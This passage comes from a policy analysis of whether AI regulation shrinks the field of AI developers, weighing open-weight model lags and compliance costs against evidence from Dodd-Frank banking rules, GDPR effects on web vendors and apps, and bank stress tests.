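Here *C* is the amount of computation and α is a small positive number. If α is 0.05, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computation has an error only 12 percent higher. So a developer can spend far less to nearly match the best model than to beat it.

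The eight-month halving alone is too slow to support Goldstein and Salib's suggestion that matching a frontier model becomes cheap within six months. At that rate, matching a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $590 million in six months, $350 million in a year and $125 million in two years. V3 appeared about 21 months after GPT-4, by which time the halving would have cut a cost of $100 million to about $16 million. DeepSeek did better than that trend, so V3 is an unusually favourable example.

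Goldstein and Salib also doubt that a large customer base gives a lasting advantage. Developers now improve their models mainly by having them solve problems with checkable answers, and conversations with users help little with this. They also point out that Google, which invented the design behind modern language models and had more money and computers than anyone, lost the lead to two startups. They deliberately leave out the markets for chips and cloud computing, where Korinek and Vipra find the most concentration. By one estimate, Nvidia had 98 percent of sales of data-centre graphics chips in early 2024.

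Vipra and Korinek expected a few leaders with intense competition behind them, and Goldstein and Salib describe a frontier of roughly four firms with many followers. They disagree about whether those four can overcharge their customers, but both analyses suggest that only a handful of developers could build the best model even without safety rules.

### What the open-weight lag and the rankings show

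If followers can catch up cheaply, open-weight models should stay close behind the best closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap in days by finding, for each major open-weight model, the first closed model that had scored as high on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

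The lag rose and then fell. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 using its own index, which combines many tests.

The followers lag further behind on other tests. The best open-weight model trails by six to seven months on cybersecurity, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. One likely explanation is that developers tune their models to questions they can see. Raschka adds that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private,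 which would make the true lag longer.

Even so, followers have stayed within a year of the leaders on all these measures, which supports Goldstein and Salib's claim about speed. The evidence on price is weaker. Followers may spend far less than the leaders, but most of these followers are not small firms. Amazon is one of the largest cloud companies, Meta paid for Llama with advertising revenue, and Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, has Alibaba and Tencent among its investors.

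The leading developer changes often, but among very few companies. On 23 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index, and Google was closer to the top than at any time since February (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Less than three weeks later, *The Epoch Brief* reported a record score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). On another index, the top four models on 1 September were all closed and the next four were all open-weight, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

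New companies sometimes reach the frontier. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had one of the three highest-rated models. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that the frontier is open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts", but very few people are willing to spend that much. If lawmakers repealed every rule described in the previous section, there would most likely still be three to five developers at the frontier and perhaps ten not far behind. Compliance costs could matter more for those ten than for the leaders.

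### Where compliance could still decide the matter

As it becomes cheaper to follow the frontier developers, compliance becomes relatively more expensive. Suppose a second-tier developer trains a model of 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU's systemic-risk duties begin, and better methods have cut the cost of the training run to €15 million. The Future Society estimates that compliance for a model of that size costs just under €1 million, which would add 6.5 percent to the cost of the run. Ten times that amount would add 65 percent. Compliance would be a smaller share of the developer's whole budget, which includes other costs. But as computation becomes cheaper, the EU's threshold will cover poorer companies, and it has no revenue test like the American one to exempt them.

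Goldstein and Salib's argument therefore supports the critics of regulation in one respect. The less it costs to follow the leading developers, the larger a fixed legal cost is relative to a follower's other costs, and these followers are the companies that keep the leaders' prices down.

Publishers of open-weight models face a further difficulty because they earn nothing from most of their users. Meta could afford to give Llama away because it makes its money from advertising. A publisher with no such business would have to pay for compliance out of grants, investment or the sale of related services. Open-weight publishers also cannot see what people do with downloaded copies or take those copies back, so they would struggle with any duty to monitor use or withdraw a dangerous model. An outright ban would stop them from releasing weights however much money they had. Mozilla reports that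 Washington debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. On Mozilla's September ranking, a ban would have removed four of the eight best models, far more than any plausible paperwork could.

European developers cannot easily avoid European law, because Europe is their home market, but they lack computing power as well as legal certainty. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, which leaves roughly 18 percent for Europe and everywhere else. That shortage could by itself explain why only one of the 12 developers that ITIF counts above the EU's higher threshold is European. Privacy law may add to the problem, apart from the paperwork it requires. Korinek and Vipra note that restrictions on passing data between firms can favour the firms that already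 hold the most data, and can give developers a reason to merge with them.

A foreign company can also stay out of Europe. One that expects €10 million a year in profit from European customers will pay €1 million to comply, while one that expects €500,000 will not. The number of developers in the world stays the same, but European buyers have fewer to choose from, and those that remain are the larger ones. Staying out may not be enough to avoid the AI Act, however. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases to the public. Selling in Europe without complying has also become riskier, because the European Commission gained the power in August 2026 to restrict a model's access to the market, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

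### Departures and delays

Three AI startups gave up much of their independence in 2024. In March, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and gave the company a licensing deal worth $650 million. Amazon made a similar arrangement with Adept, and Google DeepMind with Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra suggest that the rising cost of the best models was an important factor in all three deals. This is their interpretation rather than the founders' testimony, but the timing fits rising costs better than regulation, since neither the EU's duties for model providers nor the state laws applied yet.

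Companies blame the law for some delayed and withheld products. In June 2026 Apple kept its new Siri AI off iPhones and iPads in the EU. The company said that regulators had rejected all its proposals for complying with the Digital Markets Act, as Stan (2026) reports in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*. Apple has an interest in making the law look unreasonable. Even if its account is right, the Digital Markets Act is a competition law for the largest technology platforms, so the case is weak evidence of how safety rules affect small developers. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) attributes delays to privacy law instead. Slower releases make Europeans wait for products, but they do not reduce the number of developers unless the lost sales put one out of business.

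Other delays are not clearly due to regulation. OpenAI postponed its latest model in September 2026, the same month it signed the White House commitments. Euronews' *OpenAI postpones release of latest AI model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the delay to security rather than the cost of compliance. That same month, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) described a wait of about three months. A legal obstacle could cause such a wait, but so could a developer's caution about who may use a powerful model.

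It may soon become harder to tell whether regulation or something else is reducing the number of developers. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the early internet platforms, which lost money for years until investors stopped funding them and only a few companies survived. Two more state laws take effect in January 2027. If investors cut funding for AI that year, developers will close just as new compliance costs begin, and some people will blame the law. A fair test would compare similar second-tier developers on either side of a legal threshold, such as those that sell in Europe and train just below or just above 10²⁵ FLOP. If both groups shrink at the same rate, the law is probably not the cause.

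## Did costly rules shrink the field in banking and web technology?

AI rules are still too new for anyone to make that comparison, but banking and web technology have longer records. American banks came under the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, and websites and apps with European users came under a strict privacy law in 2018. Both times, critics predicted that compliance costs would drive out small firms. Researchers have since counted the firms that left and the new ones that opened, and measured the market shares of those that stayed.

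### Dodd-Frank and the small bank

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010 in response to the financial crisis. The statute runs to about 850 pages, and by late 2013 regulators had added nearly 19,000 pages of rules, with more than half of the rules still to come. The Act made mortgage lenders check that borrowers could repay, restricted banks' trading on their own account, capped debit-card fees and required stress tests. It also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to write and enforce rules on consumer loans and accounts.

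The rules mainly targeted the largest banks. Congress exempted banks with less than $10 billion in assets from the cap on debit-card fees, the stress tests and direct CFPB supervision. But a small bank still had to read each new rule to find out whether it applied. *Regulatory Change and Community Banks* (2020), by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), lists 157 rules and programmes between 2008 and 2019 that affected community banks, the small banks that mostly lend in their own area. That is one every 28 days, though some of them helped small banks.

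Fixed costs of this kind reduce a small bank's return on assets far more than a large bank's. The FDIC cites an estimate that hiring half an extra employee lowers the yearly return on assets by 0.14 percentage points at the median bank with less than $50 million in assets. For a bank with $30 million in assets, that is $42,000 a year. The same $42,000 would lower the return at a $10 billion bank by about 0.0004 percentage points.

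### The case that the Act drove consolidation

In *The State and Fate of Community Banking*, a Harvard working paper, Lux and Greene (2015) measured the share of American banking assets held by banks with less than $10 billion in assets. That share shrank by 6 percent between mid-2006 and mid-2010, a period that included the financial crisis, and by more than 12 percent in the four years or so after the Dodd-Frank Act passed. Banks with less than $1 billion lost 19 percent of their share. Lux and Greene conclude that complex and poorly coordinated regulation was speeding up consolidation.

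Their own longer data series weakens this argument. Community banks' share of banking assets fell from over 40 percent in 1994 to around 20 percent twenty years later, or roughly 3.4 percent a year. It fell about 1.5 percent a year during the crisis and about 3 percent a year after the Act. The crisis years were the exception, perhaps because large banks were then losing money while community banks as a group were not. The faster decline after 2010 therefore looks more like a return to the old trend than a new one.

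In Credit Slips' *Size Matters* (2015), Adam Levitin points out that the CFPB's first important rules were not in force for most of the period that Lux and Greene studied. The CFPB did not open until a year after the Act passed, and those rules took effect only in January 2014. A reader replied that markets react to rules before they take effect. Levitin answered that money does not move from small banks to large ones until a bank changes its prices or service. That is a fair answer about market share, but an owner deciding whether to sell a bank could well act on rules still to come. Levitin attributes the decline to scale. About ten banks have 90 percent of the credit-card market, because card issuers need mass marketing, data analysis and computer security that a small bank cannot afford.

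The evidence that compliance costs rose is stronger than the evidence that they changed market share. In the summer of 2013 the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, surveyed about 200 small banks in 41 states. *How Are Small Banks Faring Under Dodd-Frank?* (Peirce, Robinson and Stratmann, 2014) reports that the median number of compliance and legal staff had risen from one to two since the Dodd-Frank Act. The median bank had 52 employees, so the extra person was about 2 percent of its workforce. Some 83 percent of the banks said their compliance costs had risen by more than 5 percent, and about a quarter were considering a merger.

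The banks chose whether to answer the survey, and most heard of it through trade associations, so those that responded may have been unusually concerned about regulation. The survey may also have missed some of the most burdened banks. One declined because it was "too busy working on Dodd-Frank to fill out your survey".

Thomas Hogan and Scott Burns instead used banks' accounts to estimate that noninterest expenses, everything a bank spends apart from interest, rose by $64.5 billion a year after the Dodd-Frank Act (summarised in Hogan, 2019, *Costs of Compliance With the Dodd-Frank Act*). The percentage increase was larger at small banks. Regulation is a likely cause, because spending on items such as lawyers and consultants jumped once, when the Act passed, while salaries rose in step with the number of rules. But noninterest expenses also include branches, software and ordinary staff, and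 roughly half of the increase outside salaries falls under "other", so the figure may include costs unrelated to compliance.

Community banks' noninterest expenses fell slightly relative to their assets after 2008, according to the FDIC. This ratio can fall even when spending rises in dollars, as long as assets grow faster. It can also fail to reflect a rule's effect if banks drop a product to avoid the rule. Between 2013 and 2019, more than half of the community banks with under $1 million in mortgages cut their mortgage holdings by at least 5 percent a year, compared with about 11 percent of all community banks. New mortgage rules may have made very small mortgage businesses not worth running, but competition from online lenders could have done the same, and the FDIC could not separate the two. In these cases, borrowers may have lost a mortgage lender even though the bank stayed open.

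### Why people stopped opening banks

The sharpest change after 2010 was the drop in new banks. From 1976 to 2009, Americans founded more than 130 banks a year on average, and nearly 300 in some years. From 2010 to 2015, they founded four in total. *Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich, 2014), a Federal Reserve working paper revised in 2016, estimated how much of this decline would have happened without new regulation.

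Their model treats every American county in every year as a place where someone might open a bank. Someone does so if the expected profit is positive:

$$aX_{ct} + b\,i_t + d\,r_{ct} + g\,R_t + \varepsilon_{ct} > 0$$

Here *c* is the county and *t* is the year. *X* stands for local demand, such as population and income, *i* for the short-term interest rate, and *r* for the credit risk of local borrowers. *R* is a set of indicators for banking laws, each equal to 0 before its law passes and 1 afterward, and ε is random error. The last indicator becomes 1 in 2010, when Dodd-Frank passed. Adams and Gramlich fitted one version to about 118,000 county-years from 1976 to 2013, leaving out credit risk because the records did not go back far enough. A second version starts in 1999 and adds unemployment and credit records.

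Interest rates matter because a new bank's profit depends heavily on the current rate. It has only recent loans and keeps far more of its money in short-term funds, while an old bank still holds loans it made when rates were higher. Between 1984 and 2013, the correlation between the short-term rate and the interest margin (what a bank earns on loans minus what it pays for funds) was 0.92 for new banks and 0.27 for large established banks.

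With the model fitted, Adams and Gramlich could change the economy and the 2010 switch separately. The 1976 to 2013 version gives these predictions:

| New banks a year | Economy of 2006 | Economy of 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 switch off | 143 | 35 |
| 2010 switch on | 7 | about 2 |

(The bottom-right figure comes from multiplying the two effects. The other three are Adams and Gramlich's, rounded.) Low interest rates and weak demand alone cut the number from 143 to 35, a fall of 76 percent. The version that starts in 1999 gives 75 percent, and most of Adams and Gramlich's other versions give between 61 and 86 percent. They conclude that at least 75 percent of the fall would have happened without any change in regulation.

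Regulation could still have caused more than a quarter of the decline. Turning on the 2010 switch in a healthy economy cuts the number from 143 to 7, a fall of 95 percent. The two percentages add up to more than 100 because an investor can have two reasons to stay away, either of which would be enough. The switch also captures everything else that changed around 2010, such as a greater fear of risk and any unusual effects of rates near zero. Adams and Gramlich therefore say that regulation alone could have caused anywhere from none to 93 percent of the decline.

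Other evidence in their paper suggests that rules for new banks were not the whole cause. In 2009 the FDIC began holding new banks to their approved business plans for seven years instead of three, and some in the industry blamed this for the lack of new banks. But existing banks, which the seven-year rule did not cover, also opened far fewer branches in new markets at about the same time.

The estimate for interest rates is less certain than one would expect from 118,000 observations. Because every county has the same interest rate in a given year, the estimate rests on 38 yearly values. The rate had never fallen below 1.1 percent before the crisis, so Adams and Gramlich had little evidence of how investors behave when it is almost zero.

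### When interest rates rose

The Federal Reserve raised its benchmark interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to between 5.25 and 5.5 percent in July 2023, about the level of 2006. Community banks' operating income rose markedly, but few new banks opened. Nine received charters in 2023, and the average from 2010 to 2024 was below seven a year (Jones, Myers and Wilkinson, *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation*, Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, 2026).

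If low rates and a weak economy had been the only obstacles, the number of new banks should have recovered to something like the 143 in the table's top row. The bottom row is much closer to what happened in 2023. With the 2010 switch still on, the two main versions of Adams and Gramlich's model predict seven and nine new banks a year in an economy like that of 2006. The match is partly luck, since 2023 differed from 2006 in other ways and the two studies count new banks slightly differently. Still, some obstacle that appeared around 2010 remained after rates rose.

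Jones and colleagues put more weight on technology than on regulation in explaining how many new banks opened. A bank once needed a branch near its customers, which protected small banks from distant competitors. Online and mobile banking removed much of that protection, and large banks can spread the cost of the software over millions of accounts. The study examined how the number of new banks each year from 1960 to 2023 was related to economic growth, interest rates, regulation, population trends and business investment in information technology. Investment in information technology had the largest effect.

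Regulation mattered too. At 2023 values, the model predicts 16 new banks a year. A typical-sized fall (one standard deviation) in the number of pages in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules, would add four. A similar fall in the capital with which new banks open would add seven. The article gives two inconsistent figures for how many banks both changes together would add, 13 and five to six. Multiplying the separate effects gives about the higher figure. Either increase would leave the total far below the 1960–2006 average of 185 a year.

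These results don't show how much each cause contributed. Investment in information technology grew over most of the period, so its apparent effect may reflect other things that grew alongside it, and the Federal Register covers the whole economy, not just banking. Still, given the study, repealing bank rules alone seems unlikely to return the number of new banks to its old level.

### When regulators eased

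The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) grants national bank charters, one of the two routes to opening an American bank. The other is a charter from a state. The OCC's *De Novo Bank Charters* (2026) gives the number of applications and approvals in each year, of which these are a selection:

| Year | Applications | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 57 | 47 |
| 2009 | 22 | 13 |
| 2012 | 0 | 0 |
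| 2020 | 15 | 6 |
| 2023 | 5 | 2 |
| 2024 | 1 | 0 |
| 2025 | 18 | 7 |
| 2026, to 5 August | 22 | 14 |

The jump came after President Trump appointed new regulators at the start of 2025. Seay and Mangulabnan (2026) report for S&P Global that the FDIC's chairman said he wanted more new banks and encouraged the agency to be flexible. Before the financial crisis, a group could open a bank with as little as $10 million in capital, but regulators later came to expect at least $20 million. From the start of 2025 to July 2026, the FDIC approved two banks with less than $20 million, compared with one in 2023 and 2024 combined.

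Technology and interest rates don't easily explain such a sudden rise. Large banks did not lose their advantage in software in 2025. Fifteen groups applied in 2020, when the Federal Reserve cut its rate to zero, but only one did in 2024, soon after rates had peaked. Applicants evidently respond to how they expect regulators to treat them. An application takes time and money, and few people will spend either if they expect a refusal.

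This is weaker evidence about yearly compliance costs. Regulators mainly eased the conditions for opening a bank, and the reported changes would do little to lower the cost of running one. Many applicants also did not plan to open the kind of bank that Lux and Greene were worried about. Seay and Mangulabnan count eight groups applying for deposit insurance for a traditional community bank in the first half of 2026. Even if all eight had sought national charters, they would make up little more than a third of the 22 applications. Other applicants wanted trust banks, which mainly look after assets for customers. Only three community banks opened in 2025, and four more had opened by July 2026.

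Local conditions also matter. Florida has had 22 new or proposed community banks since 2016, while 18 states under the same federal rules have had none since 2008. Oregon and Ohio have tried tax relief. Six banks have opened in Ohio since its law took effect in 2021, but the founder of one, Fortuna Bank, said the tax relief was not a major factor and the bank had not yet made a profit to use it on.

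### A decline that began before 2010

The number of American banks had been falling for decades before Dodd-Frank. Peirce and colleagues counted 11,058 banks with $10 billion or less in assets in 1993 and 6,279 in 2013. Rules can keep firms in a market as well as drive them out, and much of the earlier decline followed the removal of rules. Many states had limited where a bank could open branches, so a company that wanted to operate in several places had to own several banks. As lawmakers lifted those limits in the 1980s and 1990s, such companies merged their banks. Levitin argues that the United States had thousands of banks only because the old rules stopped any bank from growing too large.

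Community banks did leave the industry faster after the Act. Between 2014 and 2019, just over 4 percent of them sold themselves to an unrelated bank or closed voluntarily each year, above the previous record of 3.7 percent in 1997. But most of the buyers were other community banks, and larger banks were consolidating even faster. The FDIC thinks the pace of new regulation may have contributed, along with technology, low interest rates and owners who could not find a successor, but it does not estimate how much regulation contributed.

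### Web technology after Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It applies to any firm, wherever it is based, that handles the personal data of people in the EU. Firms must limit the data they process and have a legal ground for processing it, which for most websites means the visitor's consent. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

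Most websites rely on outside companies, called vendors, to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos, and these vendors often receive personal data. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites during 2018 through a connection that made them appear to be in France, and used software to record which vendors each site contacted. One week after the law took effect, the average number of vendors per site had fallen by about 15 percent, from 14.5 to 12.5. Three-quarters of the fall came within two days of the law taking effect, so the law is very likely the cause.

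Johnson and colleagues then calculated the HHI, counting a vendor's market share as its share of all the links between websites and vendors:

| HHI | Before the GDPR | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | 367 |
| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | 1,862 |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | 4,093 |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | 4,103 |

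Concentration among all vendors rose by 17 percent in a week. The overall concentration index is low because it treats hundreds of companies with different products as one market. Within single categories, Google or Facebook often already dominated, and the law strengthened their position. Among websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one, 98.9 percent kept Google's.

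Concentration increased here without any vendor having to close. A website that passes data to a careless vendor may be held responsible, so website owners used fewer vendors and kept the biggest ones. Johnson and colleagues suggest that owners expected a better product or better compliance from them. The shift was about the same whether or not a site asked visitors for consent, which suggests that owners made the choice rather than visitors.

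By the end of 2018, the index for all vendors had returned to its starting level. Of the four largest categories, only advertising, which regulators watched most closely, remained more concentrated, by about 6 percent. One possible reason is weak enforcement. Regulators issued no fines over these practices until December 2020, and website owners may have concluded that they could safely bring vendors back. Another is that the use of vendors was already growing by about 6 percent a year, which would hide a lasting effect of the law. Johnson and colleagues had no comparable group of websites outside the law's reach to measure that growth, so they trust the one-week figures more than the year-end ones.

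### Apps that left and apps that never came

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between July 2016 and October 2019. They report that over a third of the available apps left the store when the GDPR took effect and that the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47 percent.

Their account of why this happened applies to any new product. A developer launches an app if the revenue it expects, *r*, exceeds the cost of development, *C*₀. The GDPR lowers revenue by some amount Δ, because personal data becomes harder to sell or to use for advertising, and raises the cost to *C*₁. The condition for launching an app changes from

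$$r > C_0 \quad\text{to}\quad r - \Delta > C_1$$

Suppose a developer expects €10,000 in revenue from an app that costs €8,000 to build. If the law reduces the expected revenue by €1,000 and raises the cost by €2,000, the developer drops the idea. The owner of an existing app already knows what the app earns and only has to compare that with the cost of making it comply.

The apps that left had few users, so their loss did little harm. Janßen and colleagues argue that the missing new apps mattered more, because nobody can tell in advance which will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps, which would not have happened if developers had known which apps people would want. Using a model of demand, they estimate that consumers eventually lose about a third of the value they get from apps, not counting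 any benefit from better privacy.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study has no control group and leaves out an important variable, so it probably overstates how many apps left because of the law. A control group is hard to find because the GDPR covers any app with European users. Janßen and colleagues partly answer the criticism for new apps. The number entering Apple's store had also fallen by about half by late 2018, so a change in Google's own policies is unlikely to have caused the drop. They offer no such comparison for the apps that left.

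In their survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had given up altogether, so it may understate the effect. It is good evidence that the law drove out some apps, but it cannot confirm that a third of apps disappeared because of the law.

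### What carries over to AI

Evidence about small banks applies poorly to frontier developers, which are much larger. One more compliance officer was a noticeable expense for a bank with 52 employees. The heavier duties in the American AI laws start at $500 million in revenue, and The Future Society estimates that compliance takes well under 1 percent of spending on a frontier model. Small banks are more comparable to a firm with a few dozen staff that builds hiring or education software on another company's model. Such a firm will come under the EU's high-risk rules from December 2027. It may drop one product rather than close, as some small mortgage lenders seem to have done.

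Software gave large banks an advantage of scale that exempting small banks from rules could not remove, and the cost of computing gives large AI developers a similar advantage.

The bank and app studies both suggest that counting closures misses much of a rule's effect, because the larger effect may be to stop newcomers from entering. This applies best to AI developers just behind the frontier, where a newcomer's prospects are hard to predict. The frontier has few potential entrants to lose, because a company must raise billions to build a leading AI model. Apps, by contrast, cost so little to make that 200,000 appeared every quarter before the GDPR.

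Bank charters are a precedent for licensing AI developers. A new bank needs permission, deposit insurance and, usually, $20 million before it can open, and applications rose quickly once regulators became more welcoming. No AI law now in force requires developers to get a licence. The charter figures therefore support critics of licences for powerful AI much more than critics of requirements to publish safety plans or report incidents.

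Customers' preference for large suppliers may carry over most directly to AI, and an exemption for small developers would not prevent it. A hospital that fears legal trouble over an AI system may choose the best-known developer, just as website owners kept Google. An exemption could even strengthen this preference if it leaves small developers without the audits or safety plans that cautious buyers want. The shift would probably be slower than it was on the web, where a site with 14 vendors could quickly drop two, because a company that has built its products around one AI model cannot switch so easily. For the same reason, customers who did move to a larger developer would be slower to return.

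The effect will also be harder to measure in AI. Researchers had thousands of banks and millions of apps to study, so one departure hardly mattered. But if one of five equal AI developers closes and the other four divide its customers equally, the HHI rises from 2,000 to 2,500, whatever the reason for the closure. The EU's AI Office gained its powers over model providers only in August 2026, so earlier figures reflect a law that nobody was yet enforcing. On the web, most of the increase in concentration faded while regulators issued no fines, and no one knows whether it would have lasted if they had.

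## Did regulation make the surviving banks more alike?

The number of surviving banks does not show whether they hold the same kinds of loans, so economists have studied the annual stress test, which the Dodd-Frank Act made compulsory for large American banks. Much of their research covers the same 19 banks from the first test onward, so closures cannot explain the changes they found.

### One scenario for every bank

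In a stress test, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, writes a scenario for an imaginary crisis, with figures for variables such as unemployment, economic growth and house prices. Each bank submits a detailed account of its holdings, and the Fed uses its own model to estimate how much the bank would lose and how much capital it would have left. Capital is the owners' stake in the bank, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Judge writes in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a paper published by Microsoft, that a bank left with too little capital usually has to rebuild it by cutting dividends or share buybacks. The Fed now tests banks with at least $100 billion in assets. Retail Banker International reports that the 2026 test covered 32 banks and imagined a deep global recession with added trouble in property and corporate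 debt.

Bräuning and Fillat (2020), in *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Bank Lending*, reduce the test to one condition:

$$\frac{e + \tilde{r}(s)^\top a}{w^\top a} \ge \bar{k}$$

Here *e* is the bank's capital, *a* lists the amount it holds of each asset, and *r̃(s)* lists the returns that the Fed's model predicts for those assets in scenario *s*. The weights *w* count riskier assets more heavily, and *k̄* is the minimum ratio. Because the predicted returns are the same for every bank, two banks with equal capital and the same recorded holdings get the same result, even if one knows its borrowers much better.

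Suppose two banks each have $100 billion in loans and $12 billion in capital. The first has lent $80 billion against commercial property and $20 billion to companies, and the second has done the reverse. In the scenario, property loans lose 10 percent and company loans lose 4 percent. The first bank loses $8.8 billion and has $3.2 billion in capital left, while the second loses $5.2 billion and has $6.8 billion left. If the minimum is $5 billion, the first bank can pass by moving $30 billion from property to company loans, which makes its portfolio much more like the second bank's.

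Suppose the next real crisis hits companies instead, so that company loans lose 12 percent and property loans lose nothing. The two banks together would have lost $12 billion with their original portfolios, but after the adjustment they lose $15.6 billion.

The banks do not have to coordinate for this to happen. In Bräuning and Fillat's model, each bank chooses its portfolio to minimise

$$E\left[(e^* - e_0 - r^\top a)^2\right] + c\,E\left[(e^* - e_0 - \tilde{r}^\top a)^2\right]$$

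The first term is the cost of missing the bank's capital target *e\** in real life, given its starting capital *e₀* and actual returns *r*. The second is the cost of missing the target in the test, which the bank weights by *c*. Because all banks have the same beliefs about returns in the test, a larger *c* pushes them all away from the same assets. They become more alike if they differed enough to begin with. The model holds starting capital fixed, so it leaves out the option of passing by raising more capital.

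### What 19 banks did with their loans

Bräuning and Fillat (2019), in *Stress Testing Effects on Portfolio Similarities Among Large US Banks*, used confidential loan records that tested banks must give the Fed. They divided each bank's portfolio into shares, for example by region or by the borrower's credit rating, and calculated the distance between every two banks:

$$d_{ij} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\alpha_{ik} - \alpha_{jk})^2}, \qquad \text{similarity}_{ij} = 1 - \frac{d_{ij} - d_{\min}}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}}$$

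Here *α* is the share of a bank's portfolio in category *k*, and *K* is the number of categories. The closest pair scores 1 and the most distant pair scores 0.

Between 2011 and 2017, the average similarity of the tested banks' overall holdings rose by about 5 percent. It hardly changed among large banks that did not take the test, although it had been about the same in both groups before. The 2020 paper also measured distance in a second way and found that similarity rose by about 6 percent. The score has no natural unit, so these percentages show the direction of the change better than its importance.

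Loans to companies converged more. Similarity by credit rating and by region rose by almost 10 percent, mainly because the pairs of banks that had been least alike became more similar. The Fed had disclosed that its model estimated a company's chance of default from its industry and the bank's rating of it, which could explain the convergence in ratings. The disclosure does not explain why similarity by region rose as much as similarity by rating, or why similarity by industry rose only half as much. Commercial property loans became more alike in region and in loan size relative to property value, but not in property type or rating.

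Some of this could have happened without a test, because many banks will lend more in a region that is growing quickly. Bräuning and Fillat therefore looked at what banks did after a bad result, which came partly as a surprise because the Fed kept its model secret. The tenth of banks with the largest capital losses in a test later made their overall portfolios more like those of the banks that had done well, especially the very best. In company lending, only banks that had done badly overall *and* had large losses on company loans moved towards the best performers. There was no such movement in property lending. With 19 banks, the worst tenth is only about two banks a year, so this result rests on few cases.

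*The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Banks' Portfolio Similarity* (Bräuning and Fillat, 2025), the journal version, traces the convergence to banks cutting back the loans that lose most in the test. The pattern holds even between assets that count equally towards ordinary capital requirements, which makes other capital rules a less likely explanation. The 2020 paper compared different banks' lending to the same company, to separate a bank's reluctance to lend from a company's reluctance to borrow. Companies that relied on banks with poor stress-test results could not replace the lost credit. Investment growth fell by 14 percentage points more at companies that borrowed only from such banks than at similar companies that did not.

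Individually, the tested banks generally became more diversified, but together they became more concentrated. Suppose there are three banks of equal size, and one lends only to factories, one only to shops and one only to farms. If the HHI is calculated for loan types instead of firms, it is 10,000 for each bank and 3,333 for the three together. Now suppose every bank changes its lending to 60 percent factories, 20 percent shops and 20 percent farms, so that all three depend mostly on factories. Each bank's HHI falls to 4,400, while the HHI for the three together rises to 4,400.

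Bräuning and Fillat warned in 2019 that a more concentrated system is not necessarily riskier, since the banks might have converged on safer borrowers. The 2025 version reports that the banks did come to contribute more to systemic risk, the danger to the financial system as a whole.

### What share prices suggest

Two loans in the same category, such as loans to manufacturers, may carry quite different risks. Gandhi and Purnanandam (2021), in *United They Fall*, used share prices instead of loan categories. They removed the part of each bank's return that followed the stock market as a whole and measured how closely the remaining returns moved together. The average correlation between two banks was between 0.01 and 0.10 from 1987 to 2008. It was 0.10 to 0.15 from 2009 to 2013, when the first formal Dodd-Frank tests took place, and reached about 0.40 by the end of 2019.

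Three comparisons help rule out a cause that affected every company. Insurers, brokers and other financial firms outside banking showed no such rise, nor did any of 12 other industries. The correlation rose by 0.08 to 0.10 more for the 50 tested banks than for 172 untested ones, after allowing for size and debt. That gap is much smaller than the rise of more than 0.25 for banks in general, so the tests were probably not the only cause. Gandhi and Purnanandam consider monetary policy and the growth of index-tracking funds as other explanations, but argue that neither would have affected tested banks more than untested ones after 2013.

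They also found that after banks failed a test, they moved more closely with other tested banks. This matches Bräuning and Fillat's finding about poor performers, although the two studies use different data.

The most worrying result concerns risks outside the test. Gandhi and Purnanandam's model gives each asset *a* the return

$$r_a = \beta_a f + \varepsilon_a$$

where *f* is an economic shock that the regulator tests for, *β* is the asset's sensitivity to it, and *ε* is a risk that the test misses. A bank managing its own risk cares about both parts. A bank under pressure to pass cares more about *β*, and may buy an asset with a low *β* even if *ε* is large. Tested banks did increase their exposure to a source of risk that Gandhi and Purnanandam had constructed to be unrelated to the shocks in the test. This is close to what critics of AI regulation fear, which is that firms remove the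 weaknesses a regulator looks for and come to share one it overlooks.

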